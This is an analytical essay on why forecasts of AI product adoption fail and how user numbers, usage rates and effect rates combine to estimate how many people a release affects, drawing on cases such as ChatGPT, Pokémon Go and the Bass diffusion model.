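Three months before GPT-6.2, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He said he had misjudged the economy's inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and want to keep using their tools the same way. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) paired the remark with a survey in which almost 49% of American adults said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, a gain of about eight percentage points a year.

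TechSpot guesses that Altman had expected a higher figure, but he did not mention the survey in the remarks it quotes. He was talking about the pace of economic change, and the number of chatbot users is a poor measure of that.

His remark is consistent with the surges. People could try Sora in an evening without replacing anything they already used. A company that changes suppliers has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, and a better model does little to speed up either task. Sudden growth is therefore more likely where people can start without giving up an old habit.

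### Why famous surges mislead

ChatGPT, the DeepSeek app and OpenClaw all made AI easier or cheaper to use, and all three surged. Selection bias makes them weak evidence that easy interfaces cause surges. People know about these products because they surged, so a list of well-known products leaves out the easy interfaces that the public ignored, such as Meta's BlenderBot, which was also a free chat window.

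The GPT Store gives an idea of how many cases are missing. Every GPT in it had a simple chat interface. If the store held 200,000 GPTs, even 100 hits would have meant a success rate of only one in 2,000.

Even a good warning sign gives many false alarms when surges are rare. Suppose that 2 in 100 launches surge, and that some sign, such as unusually heavy use by early testers, appears before 80% of surges and before 10% of other launches. Out of 1,000 launches:

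- 20 surge, and 16 of these showed the sign
- 980 do not surge, and 98 of these showed the sign
- 114 showed the sign in total, so the chance that one of them surges is 16 / 114, or about 14%

These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for any rare event. The sign is valuable because it raises the chance of a surge from 2% to 14%, while a launch without it has less than a 0.5% chance. Still, six out of seven warnings would be false. Someone who studied only the 20 surges would find the sign in 16 of them and might think it almost guarantees a surge.

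An easy interface is a much weaker sign that a launch will surge, because many unsuccessful products also have one. If 80% of surges and 50% of other launches had an easy interface, a launch with one would have about a 3% chance of surging, barely above the 2% for launches in general.

Adding a few failures to the list does not fully correct the bias, since plugins, Sora and GPT-6.2 drew press coverage only because OpenAI was already famous. A fair test would list everything a group of companies announced in a given year, record how cheap and easy to use each product was before anyone knew the outcome, and then count the surges in adoption.

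## Why developers' forecasts fail

Developers have both underestimated and overestimated adoption. Almost nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract a million people in its first week, but the company later hoped for far more from Sora than it got. The table lists the cases by date, with any known forecasts by the developer or its advisers.

| Case | What changed | Forecast | Outcome | Evidence of a wrong forecast |
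|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox 914, 1959 | Better copier on a cheap lease | Consultants saw no future for it in offices | About 2,000 copies a day per machine | Good for the consultants, none for Haloid |
| Mosaic, 1993 | Interface and installation | None known | Web traffic up about 3,400-fold in a year | None |
| AOL, 1996 | Flat price | 800,000 new members, use up by half | 1.24 million new members, use doubled | Strong |
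| Pokémon Go, 2016 | Famous brand | Worst case of 5 times expected traffic | 50 times expected traffic | Strong |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Free chat window, retuned model | Most bets at 50,000 users or fewer | 1 million in five days | Fairly strong, though accounts differ |
| Plugins and GPT Store, 2023–24 | New route to outside services | No figures | Little lasting use | Moderate |
| DeepSeek app, January 2025 | Free reasoning model | None known | Top of the US App Store in six days | Weak |
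| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Model | Enough chips for free users at launch | Paying users alone overloaded the chips | Fairly strong, but no figures |
| ChatGPT's audience, 2025 | Mature product | Target of 1 billion weekly users | 800 to 900 million | Moderate, because a target is not a forecast |
| Sora app, 2025 | App and updated model | Hopes of a mass-market hit | Daily use soon halved | Moderate |
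| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Placement | None known | 4.4 million public images in nine days | Weak |
| OpenClaw, January 2026 | Wrapper | None known | 2 million website visitors in a week | Weak |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Model, price and tools | Growth of up to 10 times a year | About 1.7 times the plan after one quarter | Fairly strong |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Model and price | Company revenue of about $62 billion a year | About $50 billion | Weak, since revenue stalled before the release |

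Only six of these 14 cases include a number that somebody set in advance. Four of the numbers were too low and two were too high. The largest errors were for ChatGPT's launch and Pokémon Go, where use was at least ten times what people had prepared for. The other four numbers were within a factor of two of the outcome.

AOL, Anthropic and, by 2025, OpenAI could extrapolate from products they were already selling. ChatGPT and Pokémon Go were new, and their nearest predecessors, a developer API and the game Ingress, had much smaller audiences. This list is also subject to selection bias, and six numbers are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that forecasts fail worst when the developer has no relevant record to extrapolate from.

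### Habituation

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, attributed the company's surprise to familiarity with the models. Willison quotes Agarwal as saying that people who work on the models "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". By November 2022, OpenAI's staff had been using GPT-3 and its successors for more than two years. They compared ChatGPT with the previous version, which was only slightly worse. Most of the public compared it with older chatbots and search engines, so the improvement looked much larger to them.

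Agarwal said this about three months after the launch, when everyone knew how popular ChatGPT was. Nobody had compared how impressed staff and newcomers were before the launch. Habituation also does not explain why most of the 50 friends and relatives who tested ChatGPT did not use it every day, since they had not spent years building language models.

Experiments provide better evidence that experts misjudge newcomers. People find it hard to set aside what they know when they predict what somebody less informed will think, a problem psychologists and economists call the *curse of knowledge*. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, describes a 1989 experiment in which one group of students saw companies' results for 1970 to 1979 and predicted the results for 1980. A second group saw the same figures as well as the actual 1980 results. The experimenters paid the second group to guess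 the first group's predictions, so these students had no reason to use the actual results. The results still influenced their guesses, although trading in a market reduced this bias by about half.

Knowing more can make a forecast too high as well as too low. Tullis and Feder (2023) link this bias to teachers' tendency to overestimate what their students know. Somebody at an AI company who makes the same mistake may overestimate two different things:

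- How familiar the public is with what a model can do. The forecaster then expects little excitement, and the forecast is too low.
- How well the public can use the product. The forecaster then overlooks the difficulty of getting started, and the forecast is too high.

ChatGPT fits the first pattern, because its chat window took almost no skill to use and most people had never seen anything like it. Plugins fit the second, because users had to know which plugin to choose and what to ask it. Neither fit is strong evidence, since it is easy to choose the matching pattern once the outcome is known.

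The training company OpenSesame describes a 1999 experiment in which Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long a beginner would need to learn phone tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail. People who already knew how to do these tasks predicted badly.

A company's own staff can be unrepresentative of its customers. Almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, but few of its customers did. Johnston and colleagues found that by June 2026 the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI was producing 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. A forecast of the public's use of Codex based on OpenAI's staff would have been much too high. A company therefore cannot correct for habituation by doubling its staff's estimates, because staff are more enthusiastic than the public about some products.

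Warning people about the curse of knowledge does not seem to reduce it. Watching strangers use the product should work better, because the forecaster doesn't have to imagine what a newcomer would do.

### Test scores and actual use

AI companies test a model's capability thoroughly before release but usually know much less about how people will respond to it, so they may rely too heavily on test scores when they forecast use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by its economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examines how closely scores and use are related.

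One study of businesses that subscribe to ChatGPT compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering, research and sales. For each department, it compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval, a test of self-contained professional tasks, with growth in the share of the department's messages that went to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models.

The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Squaring it shows that improvement on the test accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, the usual 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with both a strong relationship and none.

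The 12% does not measure how much of adoption capability causes, because every department got the new models at the same time and a comparison between departments misses any increase they all shared. That increase may have been large, because between 20 April and 22 November 2026, requests to the most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose only 1.4-fold. The study also covers people whose employers already paid for ChatGPT, so it cannot show what persuades new users to sign up. Mokski and Sarkar concluded that benchmarks may help forecast use but leave out other influences.

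Capability predicts adoption much better across whole occupations. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) divided the work of nearly 900 occupations into about 99,000 small tasks. Language models from three companies then rated each task on how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish it alone, and whether a person would keep an advantage. The economists combined these ratings into a score out of 100 for each occupation. They call it an exposure score, but it is called a task score here because "exposure" could also mean the number of people a system affects.

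The average task score rose from about 12 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. Dominski and colleagues compared these increases with a survey of American workers in 141 occupations, where the share using generative AI ranged from 5% to 87%. Adoption had a correlation of 0.71 with the increase over all four stages and 0.77 with the increase from chatbots to reasoning models, so each accounts for between 50% and 60% of the variation in adoption.

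Much of the difference between 12% and 60% probably comes from who each study compared. Dominski and colleagues included both programmers, 81% of whom used generative AI, and housekeepers, 11% of whom did. Any score that separates computer work from manual work will predict AI use well across such a wide range of jobs. The departments in OpenAI's study mostly do office work, so there is less variation to predict.

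Similar occupations can still adopt generative AI at very different rates. The task scores of software developers and web developers rose by almost the same amount, 57 and 56 points, but 79% of software developers used generative AI and only 43% of web developers did. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the survey included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

Adoption of generative AI in Europe depends greatly on the setting. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. In the fifth of the workforce whose occupations were least suited to generative AI, 1.5% used it, compared with almost 25% in the most suited fifth. But adjusting for workers' skills, computer use, workplaces and industries roughly halved the estimated effect of occupation. Adoption ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter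 in Luxembourg. A suitable occupation raised adoption more among workers who had a degree or a say in decisions at work.

Firms also vary widely in how much they use the same products. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the heaviest-using tenth of firms generate 8.3 times as much text per active user as typical firms. Text volume is an imperfect measure of use because agents produce a lot of it, but better test scores cannot explain a gap between customers with access to the same models.

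Scores are even less informative when the leading models are close together. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that more developers now have models near the top of a public ranking, that use has spread across more developers, and that developers keep distinct strengths. A customer may therefore have good reason to choose a lower-ranked model, which a forecast based on the overall ranking would miss.

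The strongest model may also cost too much to become the most popular. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reports billing data from the payment-card company Ramp for July 2026, when Opus 4.8 received 28% of its customers' spending on Anthropic's models and the stronger, more expensive Fable 5 only 8%. Fable's share of use must have been smaller still, because each request cost more. Yet the launch of GPT-5.6 that month reportedly helped raise OpenAI's annualised revenue by 35% within the quarter, so a new model can increase demand substantially.

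Capability is therefore a fairly good guide to which workers will eventually use AI, but a much worse one to how many people will start using a particular product in its first week, which is what OpenAI's staff were betting on.

### Hidden demand

A simple model shows how a large potential audience can go unnoticed. Suppose people adopt a product when its value to them exceeds the friction of using it, with both measured on the same scale. Value is normally distributed across people, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

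At a friction of 10, only the 0.6% of people who are at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean adopt the product. If the developer reduces friction to 6, the cut-off falls to 0.5 standard deviations, and 31% adopt it. In a population of 100 million, the number of users rises from about 600,000 to 31 million, even though the model has not changed.

If the developer instead improves the model and leaves friction at 10, raising everyone's value by 1 increases adoption to only 2.3%. Raising it by 4 increases adoption to 31%, the same as when friction fell by 4.

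The two results match because adoption depends only on the gap between value and friction. Removing one point of friction has the same effect as adding one point of value, so nothing in the model implies that packaging is inherently more powerful than capability. Packaging can cause a surge without a better AI model because a developer can sometimes remove a lot of friction in one day, for example by making a product free or replacing an API with a chat window. The AI model itself may improve only a little between releases.

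Because of this symmetry, someone who sees adoption jump from 0.6% to 31% cannot tell from those numbers whether value rose by 4, friction fell by 4, or each changed by 2. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as whether people had access to the same model earlier.

Equal reductions in friction also have very unequal effects:

| Friction | Share adopting | Gain from the last step |
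|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | |
| 9 | 2.3% | 1.7 points |
| 8 | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| 7 | 15.9% | 9.2 points |
| 6 | 30.9% | 15.0 points |

Reducing friction from 7 to 6 adds almost nine times as many people as reducing it from 10 to 9. A developer who had just gone from 10 to 9 might wrongly conclude that simplifying the product brings in few people.

Developers cannot correct this mistake from past use alone. A second population with an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 would also have an adoption rate of 0.6% at a friction of 10, so the developer would see the same number of users as in the first population. At a friction of 6, however, only 6.7% of the second population would adopt the product, compared with 31% of the first. From the number of existing users, the developer can tell how many people value the product above 10, but not how many value it between 6 and 10.

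OpenAI was in roughly this position before ChatGPT. Its API data showed how many people were willing to use a language model through a tool for programmers, but not how many would use a free chat window. Anthropic had better information before it launched Cowork, because non-programmers were already using Claude Code.

*Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) reports six experiments in which people who had just tried an unfamiliar product underestimated how quickly they would learn to use it. Developers who rely on testers' first impressions may therefore underestimate a product's promise, especially if they ask testers whether they expect to keep using it. This might apply to ChatGPT's early testers, who did not know what to ask, though typing a question takes less practice than learning to use a new gadget usually does.

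Some of the evidence on prices also fits the model poorly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, an AI model at half the price would have only about 4% more use. But the study compares different models, and cheaper ones are often weaker, so use may respond more strongly when the price of a single model falls. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who have already set up an account and connected their software. For them, price may be a small part of the remaining friction.

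A more basic weakness of the friction model is that nobody can measure value and friction in the same units, so an analyst can choose numbers to fit any surge after it happens. The model also assumes that people decide independently of each other, so it doesn't explain fashions such as the Studio Ghibli pictures well.

### Imitation

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described what happens when each person's decision depends on how many others have already made it. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person. This idea extends the friction model to products that become more attractive as more people use them.

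In a hypothetical group of 100 people deciding whether to try an app, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must try it first. One person has a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

1. The person with a threshold of 0 tries the app without waiting for anyone.
2. One person is now using it, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1.
3. Two people are using it, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins.
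4. The process continues until all 100 people have joined.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first user still tries the app, but everyone else is waiting for at least two users, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of the group's enthusiasm would show almost no difference between a product that everyone adopts and one that fails.

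Real groups are probably less fragile, because people do not follow exact rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes joined too early or too late. In one version, a person waiting for 2% of the group to join still has a 45% chance of joining in the next round when only 1% has joined. The stalled group of 100 has two such people, so there is a 70% chance that at least one joins and restarts adoption.

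Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability, especially in large groups. One missing person will not cause a product aimed at hundreds of millions of people to fail. But people mostly see what their own friends and colleagues do, so adoption can still stall in one community while it spreads through another.

Granovetter's example is a thought experiment, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied real choices in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

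The researchers divided the people who saw these counts among eight "worlds". Each world started with the same songs and no downloads, and its members saw only their own world's download counts. If a song's success depended only on its quality, the song should have done about equally well in all eight worlds.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. The second time, the songs appeared in a list with the most downloaded one at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

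In both experiments, popular songs were more popular in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and unpopular songs were less popular. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The best songs, as measured by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

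In Salganik and colleagues' experiment with music downloads, the share of downloads was hardest to predict for the best songs. They suggest that this is why experts fail to predict hits, even when they understand quality and public taste. If AI products behave similarly, a developer may correctly judge that a product is good and still have little idea how large its audience will be.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which researchers showed 12,207 participants false rankings that reversed the songs' true popularity. Most songs that falsely appeared popular later became popular. Early publicity might similarly give an AI product an advantage that has little to do with its quality.

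Songs are an imperfect comparison for AI tools because listeners have no objective way to check whether a song works, whereas a programmer soon finds out whether an agent has fixed a bug. The experiment also measured how a fixed group of visitors divided their downloads among 48 competing songs, so it shows that imitation makes the winner hard to predict, but not that the total number of downloads is equally uncertain. However, the researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people can talk to each other and are also affected by advertising and news coverage.

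Imitation is a plausible explanation for the surges in which people could easily see and copy users' results, as with ChatGPT screenshots and Grok's public replies. It is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's revenue, most of which came from businesses. Forecasters can account for imitation with tools such as the Bass model, a standard formula for the spread of new products, but before launch they have to guess how strong the imitation will be.

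### Correctable error and chance

Better evidence could reduce the errors that come from habituation, test scores and hidden demand. A developer can watch newcomers use a product, ask what stops them and compare the answers with how people use the current version. But OpenAI could not have learned from such research that users would settle on Studio Ghibli's style, nor could Anthropic have learned which hobby project would put its models into WhatsApp.

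Niantic could probably have avoided its first error in forecasting demand for Pokémon Go. Demand passed the company's expectations within 15 minutes, before many people could have copied other players. Most of the first players must already have been waiting for the game, so better research among Pokémon fans might have found them. Imitation could have influenced demand much more in the following weeks.

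It is harder to say how much of the error about ChatGPT was avoidable, because the staff were guessing a single number, and such a guess can be far off even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose an employee had correctly believed that there was a 98% chance of 50,000 users and a 2% chance of 5 million. The sensible guess would have been 50,000, even though the probability-weighted average was 149,000. If ChatGPT had then drawn 5 million users, the guess would have been too low by a factor of 100.

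The bets therefore do not prove that OpenAI's staff reasoned badly. The reaction to the colleague who suggested a million users is more informative. People called that guess wildly optimistic, so they apparently thought such a result was very unlikely, not merely less likely than 50,000. But an outcome with a true probability of 2% will sometimes happen, so a single launch cannot show whether they were wrong. Separating bad judgement from bad luck would require a long series of forecasts with stated probabilities, and no AI company is known to have published one.

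Chance also affects forecasts about a specific product more than forecasts about a type of product. In late 2025, somebody at a model company could reasonably have predicted that a popular personal agent would appear within a year or two, but it was close to impossible to predict that it would be OpenClaw, and in the last week of January. Similarly, in the music experiment, good songs as a group did better than bad ones in every kind of market, while the success of any one song varied.

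### Reasons to shade a forecast

Some forecasts may have been wrong because the people who made them did not report what they believed. A manager whose team will be judged against a target has a reason to set it low, while one who needs money or computing capacity has a reason to set it high. There is no direct evidence that anyone in these cases did either, but the direction of the errors fits this explanation. Bets among colleagues at OpenAI and Niantic's server plans were too low, while OpenAI's targets for users and revenue, which could help persuade investors, were too high.

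OpenAI set the high targets after several years of rapid growth, so another possible explanation for that pattern is that it simply expected the growth to continue and aimed too high.

Server capacity can be a similarly misleading guide to what a company forecast, even when the forecast was honest. Suppose that turning away a user costs a company $1 and leaving a place on its servers unused costs $3. To minimize its expected costs, the company should have enough capacity to meet demand only 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, of the time, and should expect to run out the other 75%. A free service that loses money on every chat may have costs of this kind, and so may a company like Anthropic, which could go bankrupt if it bought too many chips.

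Niantic and OpenAI's infrastructure team both reserved more capacity than they expected to need, so running out is good evidence that their forecasts were too low. Staff who bet on ChatGPT for fun had little reason to hide their opinions, but also little reason to think hard about them.

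## Forecasting how many people a release will affect

The number of users is only one part of an exposure estimate. For a fixed period, such as a week, the full estimate is:

*exposure* = *U* × *n* × *r* + *N*

*U* is the number of users, *n* the average number of uses per person, *r* the rate of a particular effect per use, and *N* the number of times the effect reaches someone who isn't a user. With Grok's image editing, most of the concern was about *N*.

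The formula counts events, and one person can account for several, so the number of people affected is often smaller. If a developer knows what share of users the effect reaches in a week, it can multiply *U* by that share instead of by *n* and *r*.

### Signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people, the figure in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

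No newer rate seems to be available, but ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users. If the rate has stayed the same, the number is now 1.8 million. The rate may well have changed, because the 400 million additional users could differ from earlier ones in age, country or reasons for using a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

Many of the people in these figures would have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful, so the figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. The number who received a bad answer would be a better measure, but it is harder to get. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time. The other 9% does not show how many of the 1.2 million people a week got a bad answer,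 because OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and said the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated answers in its mental health tests also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages. If each of the 800 million users sent 25 messages a week, 10 million of the 20 billion messages would contain such signs. If those 10 million were scattered at random, about 1.2% of users would send at least one, eight times the share that OpenAI reported. Part of the gap arises because the message count includes implicit signs. The rest suggests that a small group of people send many such messages each, so a forecaster cannot turn a rate per message into a number of people without knowing how the messages cluster. A rate per message can also miss people whose signs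 of risk are, as OpenAI wrote in a later post, "spread across messages".

### Errors in users and errors in rates

The errors in an exposure estimate multiply. If the forecast is too low by a factor of 10 for users, 1.5 for uses per person and 1.3 for the rate, the estimate is too low by a factor of 19.5. On a logarithmic scale, the error in users accounts for 78% of the total error.

The table shows how much this can matter. It applies three possible weekly rates to 100,000 users, which was the highest guess in one account of OpenAI's bets on ChatGPT, and to the million who signed up.

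| Users | At 0.10% | At 0.15% | At 0.20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 people | 150 people | 200 people |
| 1 million | 1,000 people | 1,500 people | 2,000 people |

Doubling the rate adds at most 1,000 people, while correcting the number of users multiplies every figure by ten.

A rise in users can also outweigh an improvement in safety. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. With 50% more users and no other change, the number of such answers would fall by almost half, since 1.5 × 0.35 is about 0.53. With ten times as many users, it would rise to 3.5 times the original number.

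But the rate is sometimes the bigger problem, particularly when an effect is rare. A detector might find 90% of the 1,500 affected people among a million users but wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 incorrectly, so the estimated rate would be more than seven times too high. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

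A company may also have no estimate of the rate. OpenAI's investigators originally looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI would not have known how many people were at risk even if it had forecast its user numbers perfectly.

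An estimate of how many people a release will affect can depend as much on how the effect is defined as on the number of users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort what users believed, valued or did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*, about one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, and one in 6,000 showed severe potential for distorted actions. Milder forms occurred in one conversation in 50 to 70. An estimate that includes the milder forms would be roughly 20 times as high as one limited to severe potential for distorted beliefs.

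The Decoder's article also applies the one-in-1,300 rate to ChatGPT and gets about 76,000 conversations a day, which implies a daily total of roughly 100 million. The estimate is useful for scale, but it assumes that ChatGPT and its users behave like Claude and its users. The study also measured the *potential* for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what somebody did afterwards. Even so, Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* makes the same general point, that a very low rate still affects many people when a product has a huge audience.

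### The Bass model

Marketing researchers have long forecast the spread of new products with a formula that Frank Bass published in 1969:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − *F* is the share still to come. The first bracket is the chance that one of the remaining people adopts in the next unit of time. It has two parts:

- *p*, the coefficient of innovation, is the chance that someone adopts regardless of what others do, for instance because of an advertisement.
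- *q*, the coefficient of imitation, is the strength of other people's influence. It counts for more as *F* grows.

Multiplying *F* by the market ceiling, *m*, gives the number of adopters. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn's *The Bass Model* explains that new adoption climbs to a peak and then declines if *q* is larger than *p*. If *p* is larger, new adoption is highest at launch and falls from then on, as with many blockbuster films.

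Suppose two hypothetical products both have a *q* of 0.5, with time measured in weeks. Product A has a ceiling of 10 million people and a *p* of 0.01, while Product B has a ceiling of 100 million and a *p* of 0.001. In the first week *F* is zero, so A gains 0.01 × 10 million, or 100,000 users. In the second week *F* is 0.01, so A gains another (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01) × 0.99 × 10 million, or 148,500.

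| Week | New users of A | New users of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 148,500 | 149,900 |
| 3 | 218,700 | 224,400 |
| 4 | 318,000 | 335,500 |
| 10 | 1.3 million (peak) | 3.4 million |
| 16 | 0.1 million | 12.5 million (peak) |

After four weeks, A has 785,000 users and B has 810,000, a 3% difference that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. After 16 weeks, A has 9.9 million and B has 66 million. A developer could fit the first month of data almost perfectly and still misjudge the maximum number of users by a factor of ten.

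The same problem occurs with real data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted. In simulations resembling real marketing problems, the usual method could put the ceiling 20% too low and *q* 30% too high, even though the Bass model had generated the data. Across 12 real innovations, a 10% rise in observed adoption went with a 5% rise in the estimated ceiling. The estimates shifted more in more flexible versions of the model. A later paper, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction when the adoption curve has a different skew, so a forecaster can't correct the bias by adding 20% to every ceiling.

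### A successful forecast before launch

Forecasters who lack early data can estimate the model from other evidence. In 1992, two years before the satellite television service DirecTV began, researchers used the Bass model to forecast five years of subscriptions. They set its parameters partly from a survey of what consumers said they would buy and partly by analogy with earlier products. According to their paper, *DIRECTV*, the forecast was "quite good" when compared with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

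The forecasters were judging their own work, and a company is more likely to publish a forecast that came true. DirecTV was also easier to forecast than most AI releases. Subscribers needed a dish and a monthly contract, so adoption was bound to take years. Survey respondents already knew what television was, whereas few people before ChatGPT could have said whether they wanted a general-purpose chatbot.

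Forecasting by analogy reintroduces the selection bias that comes from focusing on famous surges. Lilien and colleagues point out that a model built from past successes leaves out the chance of failure. They advise forecasters to include that chance explicitly and to estimate the ceiling on adoption separately, for example from a survey of long-term buying intentions.

### Describing a surge and dating one

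After a surge, an analyst can usually find values of *p*, *q* and *m* that fit it, but predicting when a surge will happen is much harder. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, explains that estimates of these values become stable only once the data include both the takeoff and the slowdown, the two events a forecaster most wants to predict.

The basic model also keeps *p*, *q* and the ceiling constant. OpenClaw had few users for two months, then grew rapidly after a post on a technology forum. To reproduce this, the model would need a sudden rise in *p* in late January, which nobody could have included without knowing about the post. Packaging can also change the ceiling. When a company makes a paid product free, people who would never have bought it become potential users.

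In an extended version of the model, price cuts and advertising can speed up adoption. This helps forecast the effect of changes the developer has planned, but not of a wrapper that somebody else releases. The basic model also counts only first adoptions, so it doesn't predict how long people will keep using a product. Sora's downloads could have followed a Bass curve while its daily audience was shrinking.

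### How AI forecasters have done

Specialist AI forecasters have predicted benchmark scores better than commercial growth, though the record is short. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey that collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth, and too high on how important the public would consider AI.

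Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and that they tended to be early in their careers and to expect rapid, dangerous progress. They were not typical of the public or the industry. They underestimated revenue even though they expected rapid progress. But the survey had only one question on revenue and one on public opinion, and it did not test forecasts of user numbers. Revenue can exceed a forecast because existing customers spend more, as many of Anthropic's did.

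The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise in June 2025. Its panel includes *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists three completed rounds of questions, one of them partly about adoption. No scores for the adoption forecasts appear to be public, so the panel does not yet show whether experts can predict adoption.

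Readers can also misinterpret a forecast. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement, noticed that the institute had reported answers to one question as the probabilities of different scenarios, although it had apparently not asked for probabilities. The institute corrected its report. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is not the same as predicting a 55% chance that the candidate will win. The same confusion could badly distort an exposure estimate, since "30% of adults will use this" and "there is a 30% chance that most adults will use this" require very different preparations.

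### Fast and slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, no matter how quickly the models improve, because people and institutions change slowly. They compare it with electricity, which took about 40 years to raise factory productivity substantially because owners first had to redesign their plants around it.

Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is a poor guide to the actual delay, because the forecast for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and differences in wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

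Adoption by companies has also been uneven. Chatterji and colleagues found that public companies that had bought ChatGPT's corporate version were larger and spent more on research than those that had not. The researchers distinguish buying the product from using it effectively, which takes experiments and changes to how the firm works.

The evidence for fast diffusion is equally good. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written functions in Python, a programming language, and applied it to 80 million contributions to open-source projects. In the United States, AI's share of functions rose from nothing in 2020 to about 30% at the end of 2024, with abrupt increases after the releases of GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant), ChatGPT and GPT-4. Similar releases led to less use in some other countries. The share was 24% in Germany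 and 12% in China, although many Chinese programmers use a different site that the study did not cover.

The same study found a much smaller change in output. Programmers who went from no AI use to 30% made only about 2.4% more contributions. Both sides can cite the study, one as evidence of rapid adoption and the other as evidence of a small effect on output. The data end before coding agents became common, so the effect may now be larger.

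Much of the dispute is about two different speeds, how quickly people start using a tool and how quickly organisations change around it. A new tool can reach hundreds of millions of people in a couple of years, while hospitals or factories still take decades to reorganise around it. The relevant speed for an exposure estimate depends on the effect. A chatbot can give a suicidal person a bad answer on the day they first open it, so exposure to that harm depends on the number of users. Job losses from automation depend more on how quickly employers reorganise.

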